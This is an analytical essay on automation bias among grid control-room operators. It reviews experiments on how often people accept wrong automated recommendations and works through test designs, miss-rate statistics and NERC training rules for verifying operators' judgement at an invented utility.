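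## How well do people notice that an automated recommendation is wrong?

Experiments can partly answer this question, but audits can't, because auditors read the records of whatever the company chose to test. Researchers let an automated aid give good advice for a while, make it fail, and count how many people notice. In some experiments with students, more than 40% followed the wrong advice. Experts working in their own field have usually done better, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for certified grid operators.

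### How judging advice differs from following a procedure

An operator at the invented utility who relieves an overload by procedure starts when the alarm sounds and follows the written steps, but no alarm sounds when a recommendation is wrong. A wrong recommendation appears in the same place on the screen as a good one, and may involve the same two plants and the same 100 MW.

In the earlier example, the tool relies on an outdated stored figure while a nearby line is out for maintenance. The operator first needs a reason to doubt the proposal, such as remembering the maintenance from the shift handover. Then she needs information that doesn't depend on the stored figure. Checking the tool's arithmetic won't help, because only the figure is wrong. A study of the current network would show that this pair of plants has to shift 200 MW, not 100 MW.

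She also has to finish the study in time to arrange something better. If it takes three minutes, she has 17 of her 20 minutes left. An operator who accepts the proposal and watches the flow will also discover the problem, but only after two power plants have changed their output for too little benefit.

An operator can be good at every step of a redispatch and still accept a bad automated recommendation, because none of the old steps included checking where a number came from.

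### Two kinds of error, and two ways to count them

Automation bias is relying on software without checking it. Psychologists distinguish two errors it can cause. A commission error is acting on the software's wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act on a problem because the software gave no warning.

When there is a recommendation to judge, the operator can also make the opposite mistake and turn down good advice.

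| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct | False rejection |
| Recommendation is wrong | Miss | Correct |

A miss is a commission error, but automation bias doesn't explain every miss. An operator might check everything carefully and still get the engineering wrong. Omission errors don't fit in the table, because they occur when the software makes no recommendation for the operator to accept or reject.

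The miss rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of right ones that they reject. Suppose the invented utility's tool makes ten recommendations a week, or 520 a year, and 1% of them, about five, are wrong. Operators who accept every recommendation will make the correct choice 99% of the time but have a miss rate of 100%. If they reject every recommendation instead, they will have no misses but about 515 false rejections. Operators can therefore do perfectly on either rate alone without exercising any judgement.

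### What studies of grid operators have measured

The most relevant recent work comes from TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Its GridOptions tool recommends ways to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It presents several options with evidence for and against each, partly to discourage operators from relying on it too much or too little. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it, one at a time, in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*.

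Each of the eight operators worked through 11 small tasks with GridOptions. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. Three operators also did some freer exercises and reported almost no workload. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test had no situation in which the AI offered a less than ideal solution. The study is therefore good evidence that operators can use GridOptions, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a mistake.

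The study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for critical networks such as power grids and railways. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the project's evaluation plan, which has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and failures to test how robust the AI is, while the human evaluation covers trust, workload, usability and collaboration. These human measures are useful for assessing a new tool, but an operator who accepts every recommendation would probably report high trust and low workload, so operators could score well on them and still miss many bad recommendations.

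Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) looked more directly at what operators do with recommendations in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. They studied a neural network that suggests how to resolve problems found by contingency analysis. They recorded how long the work took, how much the operator changed on the grid, and how far the grid remained outside its limits. They also measured trust with a questionnaire and mental load through variations in heart rate. The paper reports on a single pilot participant, so it mostly shows that the method is workable.

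In a later PNNL paper, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) scored continuous control actions, such as changes in generation, with a penalty. A person working with the recommendation tool had a lower penalty than the tool alone in 83% of scenarios, which suggests that participants weren't just copying its output. But compared with a person working without the tool, a person with it had an equal or lower penalty in only 57% of scenarios and a higher penalty in the other 43%.

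A utility choosing software might give that second result less attention than it deserves. But the percentages don't separate good recommendations from bad ones, so they don't measure how often people miss a bad one. A higher penalty could come from accepting a bad recommendation, or from rejecting a good one and taking a worse action.

### Planting a wrong diagnosis

Among experiments with deliberately wrong advice, a series from the Berlin Institute of Technology most closely matches a grid control room. Participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which ran automatically until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. A master alarm then came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. Meanwhile, they had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond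 to an icon that appeared at random.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an early version of this experiment in 2008 with 24 participants, some of whom had seen the aid fail during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of those participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Those who did had generally not checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip the checks.

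Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed actions to take, and the fourth had one that would carry out the actions once the participant confirmed them. All the students had passed a test on the system, and the experimenters had explicitly warned those with an aid to check each diagnosis. During the main session, the aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then got the next one wrong.

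| Group | Wrong diagnosis of the critical fault |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, actions and automatic execution | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The differences between the three aids were too small to be significant, but there is much stronger evidence of a difference between having an aid and having none. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid solved this fault, so it wasn't especially difficult. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. With a sample of that size, the true rate for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 58%.

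Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so laziness probably doesn't explain most of the misses. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings conflicted with the aid's diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

To find out why, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation immediately after each student's decision about a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice. Six of them had skipped part of the check. Four had opened all the necessary readings but couldn't report them correctly, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of those four said a gas flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the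 readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

Even if a software log shows that an operator opened the display of lines out for maintenance, she may not have taken in what was on it.

The aids helped overall. In the first experiment, students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the 18 other faults correctly, against about 91% for students without one. Including the fault that the aid got wrong, the aided students were right about 98% of the time. If their miss rate stayed at 43%, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did as badly as the unaided group. This rough calculation treats every error as equally serious, but on a grid, one wrong switching action could do more harm than several slow diagnoses. Still, a utility that considers only the misses could reject a tool that would make its operators more accurate.

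### When the software gives no warning

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same simulation to study what happens when an aid fails to report a fault. They analysed results from 23 engineering students. About half had trained with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. The rest had heard that the aid could fail but had never seen it happen. In the main session, all faced 14 faults. The aid gave no warning of the 10th or 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

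| What participants failed to catch | Had met silent failures | Had only been told about them |
|---|---|---|
| First fault without a warning | 18% | 80% |
| Second fault without a warning | 18% | 22% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A single surprise brought the second group almost level with the first. But learning that the aid could fail to raise an alarm didn't help either group catch a wrong diagnosis. The groups were tiny, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the pattern suggests that someone who is alert to missing alarms can still be a poor judge of recommendations.

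The best-known case of software failing on a real grid without alerting operators is the blackout of 14 August 2003, when FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost its alarm processor. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), its operators received no new alarms after 14:14 but took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the processor had failed. In the meantime, three high-voltage lines touched trees and went out of service. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reported that the operators didn't know about the lines and "took no action" that might have contained the outage. The state estimator at MISO, FirstEnergy's Reliability Coordinator, was also out of service for much of the afternoon.

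The 2003 blackout involved a failure of alarms and analysis. It is sometimes cited as a warning about trusting AI advice, but no program recommended a wrong action for anyone to accept. Experienced staff made an omission error, which lasted more than four times as long as the invented utility allows for clearing an overload. NERC held the operators partly responsible for not recognising the failure, though it was hard to spot because an alarm list that has stopped working looks just like one on a quiet day.

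### What changes the detection rate

The second Berlin experiment, with 88 students, found no significant difference in miss rates between an aid that failed after five correct diagnoses (14%) and one that failed after 20 (11%). Having seen an earlier failure had a much larger effect. Among students who had already seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed its next wrong diagnosis, compared with about 20% of those who hadn't seen one. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid kept being right, but they continued to check nearly everything.

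Neither result is strong evidence about errors as rare as those of a good commercial tool. The invented utility's tool makes 520 recommendations a year for 24 operators, or about 22 each. If 1% are wrong, each operator will see a wrong one about once every four and a half years. The students, by comparison, saw twenty correct diagnoses in two hours. Nobody knows whether the caution that follows a failure would last until 2031.

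Time pressure had less effect than expected on how often medical experts followed wrong AI advice in one experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments with AI support, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38, about 7% of the 560 assessments. That share was about the same with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger when the experts had to hurry.

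The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice. A utility that compared the 7% directly with the 43% from Berlin would overestimate how often experts notice wrong advice.

Workload has a clearer effect. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that decision support improved performance and reduced mental workload in process control, but that operators' awareness of the situation may fall as they come to depend on the guidance. If so, a grid operator would have more time to check a recommendation but would know less about the grid when checking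 it.

The effort involved also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. In Berlin, students looked at 98% of the necessary readings for simple faults. For the most complex faults, which they could only confirm by adjusting the system and watching what happened, they completed 91% of the checks. The students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip those adjustments.

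The invented utility's operator will probably look at the effect of a proposed redispatch if it appears on the same screen, but she will probably do so less often, especially at 4 a.m., if she has to open another program, copy in the two plants and wait three minutes.

People need access to the raw data to catch errors, but access isn't enough, since the 11 students who looked at everything still went wrong. The data also have to be independent of the recommendation. If the tool and the study the operator uses to check it rely on the same faulty network model, their results will match and both be wrong.

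Explanations do not reliably help people notice that a recommendation is wrong. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected studies of AI systems that explain their output. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The content of the explanation probably matters. An explanation such as "This pair of plants relieves the line most effectively" gives the operator no way to detect an outdated figure, while "Assumes 0.3 MW per megawatt shifted, calculated with all lines in service" would let her see the problem at once if she read it.

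### Experts, and the cost of too much doubt

The same survey gives the best reason to expect operators to notice wrong recommendations more often than students do. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. Several of the studies with a stronger effect recruited online workers for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and were trying to get through many tasks quickly. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review the advice could explain much of the bias in earlier research.

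Low rates also appear in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared participants at the United States Military Academy with the general public. As in the tumour experiment, people gave an answer before they saw a recommendation, and they could then change it. The rates at which they switched to a wrong recommendation were 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. Answering first probably made bad advice easier to resist. An operator who sees the alarm and the proposed remedy together has no answer of her own to compare with the advice.

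Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. With an automated aid, pilots made better decisions than they did without one when the aid was right, but worse decisions when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing.

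Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect when they put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that the aided students' response rate was far lower than that of students who relied on the instruments alone.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The first conclusion has held up better than the second. In an experiment by Manzey two years later, a single earlier failure cut the miss rate from about 20% to 4.5%, which is a large reduction, though not full prevention.

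Grid operators may be more likely to reject a correct recommendation than to accept a wrong one. PNNL's *Black Lightning*, a project on how operators use AI, describes them as generally sceptical of new tools. Scepticism should help them catch wrong recommendations, but it can also waste time. Suppose an operator at the invented utility rejects a correct 100 MW proposal, spends six minutes working out the redispatch herself and arrives at the same figure. With a 20-minute limit, she probably has time to do this. If two lines are overloaded at once, she might need those six minutes for the second line.

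False rejections are also easy to overlook, because the line usually ends up safely below its limit and nobody has any reason to question the log entry. A miss may leave a line overloaded, which somebody will investigate. If operators at the invented utility rejected 5% of the 515 right recommendations, they would make about 26 false rejections a year, compared with at most five misses, but the misses would probably still get most of the attention.

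### How far the results apply to certified grid operators

The percentages from the four Berlin experiments vary too much within one laboratory for anyone to expect any of them to hold in a control room. The experiments used much the same simulation and small groups of engineering students or other trainees. The share who followed a wrong diagnosis was 21% in the first, 74% in the second, 43% in the third and 12.5% in the fourth, where half the students had already seen the aid fail. Differences in practice and small samples may each explain some of this variation. Applied to the invented utility's 24 operators, these rates would mean that between three and 18 would accept the outdated redispatch.

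Certified operators would probably do better than the students. They have worked with their own network for years, while the students had known the capsule for a day or two. Operators can also ask colleagues, though Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams too.

Other differences favour the students. They knew they were in an experiment, had been warned that the aid could fail and had to stay alert for a few hours at most. An operator may have worked with a reliable tool for three years and be nine hours into a night shift. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which take months or years to develop in real work had to develop within hours in their laboratory, and that they can't tell how this changed their size.

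The patterns are more likely than the percentages to apply to certified operators, because they reflect limits of attention that certified operators share. People can look at a contradictory reading without registering it. They check less when checking is laborious, and experience with one kind of software failure may not prepare them for another. A utility could reasonably assume all of this about its own staff until it has evidence otherwise.

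Evidence of how well operators notice wrong recommendations would be hard to get from daily operations, where such recommendations may be years apart and nobody knows about the ones that operators missed. The TenneT study took place in the operators' own control room, with the tool they work with. Including one deliberately poor option among those on the screen would have given a first direct measurement, although from only eight operators.

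## What would a test of that judgement have to contain?

Suppose the invented utility wants to know whether its 24 operators would notice a wrong redispatch. The simplest test is to raise the simulated flow to 430 MW, show each operator a wrong proposal and see who accepts it. But an operator who rejects everything would pass, and so might one who checks carefully only because she expects a trick. An operator who usually misses such errors could also catch this one. A better test has to address all three problems, and most of the solutions take simulator time.

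### Right and wrong advice in the same test

The test needs right recommendations as well as wrong ones, in an order that operators can't predict.

The wrong recommendations also have to look like the right ones. In the example of the outdated figure, a nearby line is out for maintenance and the tool proposes shifting 100 MW when the overload needs 200 MW. If a line is out only in the scenarios with wrong advice, operators will soon learn to reject the proposal whenever they see maintenance on the schedule. The utility can prevent this by writing scenarios in pairs with the same outage and the same 430 MW. In one, the tool proposes 100 MW, and in the other it uses the current figure and proposes 200 MW. An operator can tell them apart only by working out how much a shift between the two plants relieves the line today.

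She needs a fair chance to do that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that successful monitoring requires noticing the relevant cues, which a poor interface or too little time can prevent. The simulator therefore needs the maintenance schedule, the network study program and the same 20 minutes that operators have at the desk. If the study program is missing, a failed test is weak evidence about the operator's judgement.

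Someone also has to decide beforehand which recommendations are right. With all lines in service, a proposal to shift 90 MW would be too small, leaving the flow at 403 MW, but an operator could sensibly accept it and add another 10 MW. The utility should leave such cases out or score "accepted with changes" separately. Cases in which the tool fails to flag a real problem need their own scenarios, because the Berlin experiments suggest that learning to catch these omissions doesn't make people better at catching wrong advice.

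### Sensitivity and response bias

A mixed test produces two rates for each operator, and signal detection theory is a way to interpret them together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for errors in AI output. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence.

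The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here a hit is a wrong recommendation that the operator rejects, so the hit rate is 100% minus the miss rate. A false alarm is a false rejection, meaning a right recommendation that the operator rejects. z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. An operator who rejects 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. An operator who decides by tossing a coin has a d′ of zero.

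Response bias has its own measure, the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to reject recommendations, and a negative c means she rejects them readily. The table shows three invented operators with the same d′ of 1.68, each facing 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| Operator | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | c | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good proposals rejected |
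|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 0 | 16 | 4 | 196 |
| Trusting | 47% | 4% | 0.91 | 9 | 11 | 39 |
| Suspicious | 96% | 53% | −0.91 | 19 | 1 | 519 |

All three operators are equally good at telling wrong advice from right. A test that counted only misses would still rank the suspicious operator first, even though she rejects more than half of the good proposals. Counting correct decisions would favour the trusting operator, who is right 95% of the time.

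The trusting operator makes about seven more misses than the balanced one but 157 fewer false rejections, so she is the better choice unless one miss does more harm than 20-odd false rejections. If a false rejection takes six minutes to rework, as in the earlier example, that is a little over two hours of work. A miss on a line close to its emergency rating could easily be worse. The utility has to compare the harm from each kind of error before it can set a pass mark, and the pass mark needs a limit on each.

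Setting the pass mark on d′ itself would be a mistake, because a flawless operator's score depends on the length of the test. The formula has no finite answer for an operator who makes no errors, so researchers adjust perfect scores slightly. Under a common rule, catching all of ten bad proposals counts as 95% and rejecting none of ten good ones counts as 5%, which gives a d′ of 3.29. On a test with five of each, a flawless operator would get only 2.56. Counts of misses and false rejections are easier to defend for individuals, while d′ is more useful for comparing groups or two versions of the tool.

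### When operators know that errors are coming

An operator is more alert than usual during a test. If half of the recommendations are wrong, she will also become far more suspicious of them than she would be on a normal shift, where perhaps 1% are wrong.

Psychologists have studied this difference mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which about half the images contained a target and one in which few did. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was not significantly smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, than for novices.

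If the same holds for automated recommendations, a test in which half the advice is wrong would measure sensitivity fairly well but underestimate the miss rate. An operator who looked balanced in the test could behave like the trusting operator once at the desk, and her miss rate would rise from 20% to 53% with no loss of ability.

Judging a redispatch takes longer and involves more reasoning than spotting a knife in a bag, so the size of the shift may not carry over. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published, and few of the studies went below 1%. Still, they found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This is worrying for control rooms, because an operator who accepts a good redispatch gets much the same kind of feedback when the flow falls a few minutes later.

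A test in which wrong advice is as rare as it is at the desk would take too long. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, an operator would have to judge about 1,000 of them to see ten errors. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 hours. If one recommendation in five were wrong, ten errors would take 50 scenarios, or 12.5 hours, but operators would still be more alert than they are at the desk.

### How airlines test pilots

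Airlines have a similar problem, since a pilot who knows that an engine will fail isn't surprised when it does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets airlines replace the standard training rules with their own FAA-approved programmes. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) describes this as replacing set hours with proficiency-based training and evaluation, which airlines derive from a detailed analysis of the job's tasks. PER-005-2 made a similar change when it dropped the 32-hour requirement for emergency training.

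The pilots' programme goes further on testing. Its federal regulation, eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005), requires a "First Look" when pilots return for periodic training. The airline assesses them on selected flight tasks before any briefing or practice on those tasks. This is meant to find skills that have faded since the last session, which practising first would hide.

Captains also face line checks, in which an evaluator watches them work on a real flight. With FAA approval, an airline can make these checks without notice. It must then check every captain at least once every 24 months, and make at least half as many checks each year as it has captains. For the invented utility, the same rule would mean 12 surprise checks a year. Pilots must also pass a proficiency evaluation in every evaluation period, with at least two periods in a cycle that normally lasts up to two years.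 R3 requires one verification, and the employer can give any amount of notice.

The regulation doesn't mention faulty automation, so the airline and the FAA decide whether a scenario includes any. The evidence for using surprise is also limited. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, a simulator study, compared ten pilots who practised control problems in an unpredictable and varied way with pilots whose practice was predictable. The two groups did equally well on the control tests, but the first coped better with an unexpected problem. The study was small, concerned training more than assessment, and used an aircraft that was hard to control. It supports varying the scenarios but can't show that a no-notice test predicts who will catch wrong advice.

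The invented utility could still copy First Look at almost no cost. Its instructors would begin a simulator day with an overload and a wrong proposal, before the briefing or any mention of the tool. A surprise check on a live shift would show how much checking an operator does on an ordinary afternoon, but the assessor would rarely see an operator miss a wrong recommendation, because nearly all of the recommendations would be right.

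### What a clean score proves

Suppose an operator faces one wrong recommendation and rejects it. The utility would like to conclude that she rarely misses them. If she misses a share p of all wrong recommendations, her chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on her miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With one scenario (n = 1), the upper bound on the miss rate is 95%. An operator who misses 95% of wrong advice would still pass a single scenario one time in twenty, so one pass rules out almost nothing.

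The next table adds the simulator time at the invented utility, assuming that each scenario takes 15 minutes, including the reset, and that the test contains equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations.

| Wrong recommendations, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Hours per operator | Hours for 24 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 45% | 2.5 | 60 |
| 10 | 26% | 5 | 120 |
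| 30 | 9.5% | 15 | 360 |
| 59 | 5% | 29.5 | 708 |

The last row would use nearly all of the 32 hours of emergency training that companies once had to give each operator every year. The 708 hours would cover only one task, yet they are about two-thirds of the time that the earlier estimate allowed for all 1,440 initial verifications.

These bounds apply to operators who miss nothing. With one miss in ten scenarios, the upper bound rises from 26% to 39%, and an operator who has missed one needs 93 scenarios to bring the bound down to 5%. A long test that allows no misses would also fail many good operators. If all 24 operators truly missed only 2% of wrong advice, about seven would complete 59 scenarios without a miss.

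The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent, which they won't be if they resemble each other. Ten versions of the outdated figure are closer to one scenario than to ten, because an operator who catches the first will look for the same fault in the rest. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios represent the errors the tool will make, and nobody can be sure of that before the tool has made them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before launch cannot cover every failure of a flexible AI agent, because nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions. A tool that only proposes redispatches is much simpler, but its developers still didn't foresee the outdated figure, or they would have fixed it. The bounds also apply only to the operator's behaviour during the test, when she is probably more alert than usual, so her miss rate at the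 desk could be above the bound even if the test had no other flaws.

### Getting more evidence from the same hours

The quickest remedy is to pool the operators' results. If each of the 24 operators faces three wrong recommendations and three right ones, the test takes 36 hours in total. If nobody misses any of the 72 errors, the upper bound on the average miss rate is about 4%. But this bounds only the average. An operator who misses half of all wrong recommendations still has a one in eight chance of catching all three of hers. The utility can therefore use a pooled result to judge whether the tool and the training work for the group, but not whether a particular operator is ready to work a shift. Pooling also requires different scenarios for different crews, because operators discuss the test with each other.

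Scoring the operator's checks as well as the decision tells the assessor more about the operator in every scenario, including those where the advice is right. The assessor has to distinguish diagnostic checks from generic ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault. For the outdated figure, looking at the 430 MW reading again is a generic check, while running a network study that includes the maintenance outage is diagnostic because its result depends on whether the proposal is right.

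The assessor can then tell an operator who rejected the 100 MW proposal because of the study from one who rejected it because she dislikes the tool. The assessor should also ask what the study showed, since some of the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in. But a fixed list of approved checks can penalise an experienced operator who finds the error by a shorter route, and assessors may disagree about which checks count. Good checking is also only indirect evidence of judgement, since an operator who ran the study and then accepted the wrong proposal has still missed the error.

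Another option is to plant errors in exercises that operators attend anyway. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports use it to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance on the job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) says that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

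Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 planted displays, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets they found without significantly increasing false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, students improved mostly at finding the kind that was planted more often. If recommendations work the same way, planting outdated redispatch figures would do little to improve an operator's judgement of bad voltage advice.

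Other results are less encouraging about planting as a way to improve performance. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, raised false alarms as well as detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted errors can still measure performance even if they don't improve it.

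Suppose each operator at the invented utility attends four simulator days a year and sees 15 recommendations each day, one of them wrong. She would see four errors a year among 60 recommendations, which is still more than at the desk but far fewer than in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations. Collecting ten results on errors for her would take two and a half years, and the software and her skill may change in that time. Together, the 24 operators would see 96 errors a year. The utility should keep planted errors off the live system, because accepting one could change the output of real power plants and operators might dismiss a genuine recommendation as a drill.

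The tool's mistakes, about five a year, make the most realistic scenarios to replay. But the utility would have only the errors that somebody noticed, and these are probably the easier ones to catch. Engineers could find the others by recalculating every recommendation afterwards with the correct state of the network. Companies that use the same product could also share the errors they find, which would give each company more cases and make it less likely that an operator remembers one from her own shift.

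All of this evidence becomes outdated when the software changes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses the European Union's rules on human oversight and compares checklists with experiments in which people have to detect errors. Checklists take little effort, but they can be completed without showing that the oversight works, while experiments take time and expertise. The paper leaves open whether to repeat the experiments after each update or change of staff.

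Repeating the ten-error test after each of four major releases would take the invented utility 480 hours a year. It could save time by giving everyone a short retest only when a release changes the kind of advice or the data behind it. A small change in accuracy can come with a larger change in how much output people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's.

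### Whether a minimum is enough

A utility could reply that this asks too much of a verification. NERC's *System Personnel Training*, the project page for PER-005-1, says the industry needs a training standard to set "minimum acceptable requirements" for training programmes. On this view, R3 should catch operators who can't do the job at all, and other safeguards should deal with occasional misses. A second operator or the Reliability Coordinator may notice a bad redispatch. The software can also simulate each proposal on the current network before displaying it.

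The arithmetic supports this reply up to a point. If the simulation removed 90% of the tool's five or so errors a year, about one error would reach the operators every two years. Even if they missed 43% of those errors, as the Berlin students did in one experiment, they would accept a wrong recommendation only once every four or five years. The utility could hardly get the same improvement by training people, and a good automatic check may well cost less than 708 hours of simulator time.

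The argument wrongly multiplies the rates as if the safeguards were independent. A simulation that uses the same outdated network model as the tool won't catch the resulting error, and a supervisor who sees the recommendation on the same screen may trust it for the same reasons the operator does. If the automatic check removes most errors, operators will see even fewer of them, and research on rare targets suggests this would make them less likely to reject the ones that remain.

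The reply is a good reading of R3, which was never meant to ensure reliability on its own, but it is a weaker reason to install a tool. Vendors and grid companies often name the operator's final decision as the safeguard against a wrong recommendation. A utility that relies on that safeguard needs some measure of how often it fails, even if the utility doesn't call this verification. A modest mixed test for each operator, combined with pooled results from routine exercises, would be a reasonable start for a company with 24 operators.

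### What R3 permits and what it requires

R3 would allow almost any of these designs, because it names no method, pass mark or number of scenarios. It requires none of them.

| Design | Does R3 permit it as verification? | Does R3 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong recommendation, announced in advance | Yes | No |
| A mix of right and wrong recommendations | Yes | No |
| Scoring the checks as well as the decision | Yes | No |
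| Surprise errors in routine exercises | Yes, with a recorded result for each operator | No |
| Pooled results only | No, because R3 covers each person | No |
| A new test after a software update | Yes | Only if the update adds or modifies a listed task, and then by any method |

Pooled results can still support the yearly evaluation of training under R1. NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* lists learning assessments and instructor observations among the possible evidence for that evaluation. If the 24 operators missed 15 of 96 planted errors, the utility could include that finding and use it to decide what to teach next. A company that must give simulator training under R4 could plant the errors in those sessions.

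Planting errors can create an awkward record. Suppose Operator 14 passed her verification in May and misses a planted error in September. R3 doesn't say that her verification lapses, but the utility now has written evidence that she accepted a wrong redispatch, and an auditor may ask how the utility responded. A utility that plants no errors won't have such a record, which could discourage the better practice. To avoid this, the utility should write down before the first exercise whether planted errors count towards verification or only training, and how many misses will lead to a retest.
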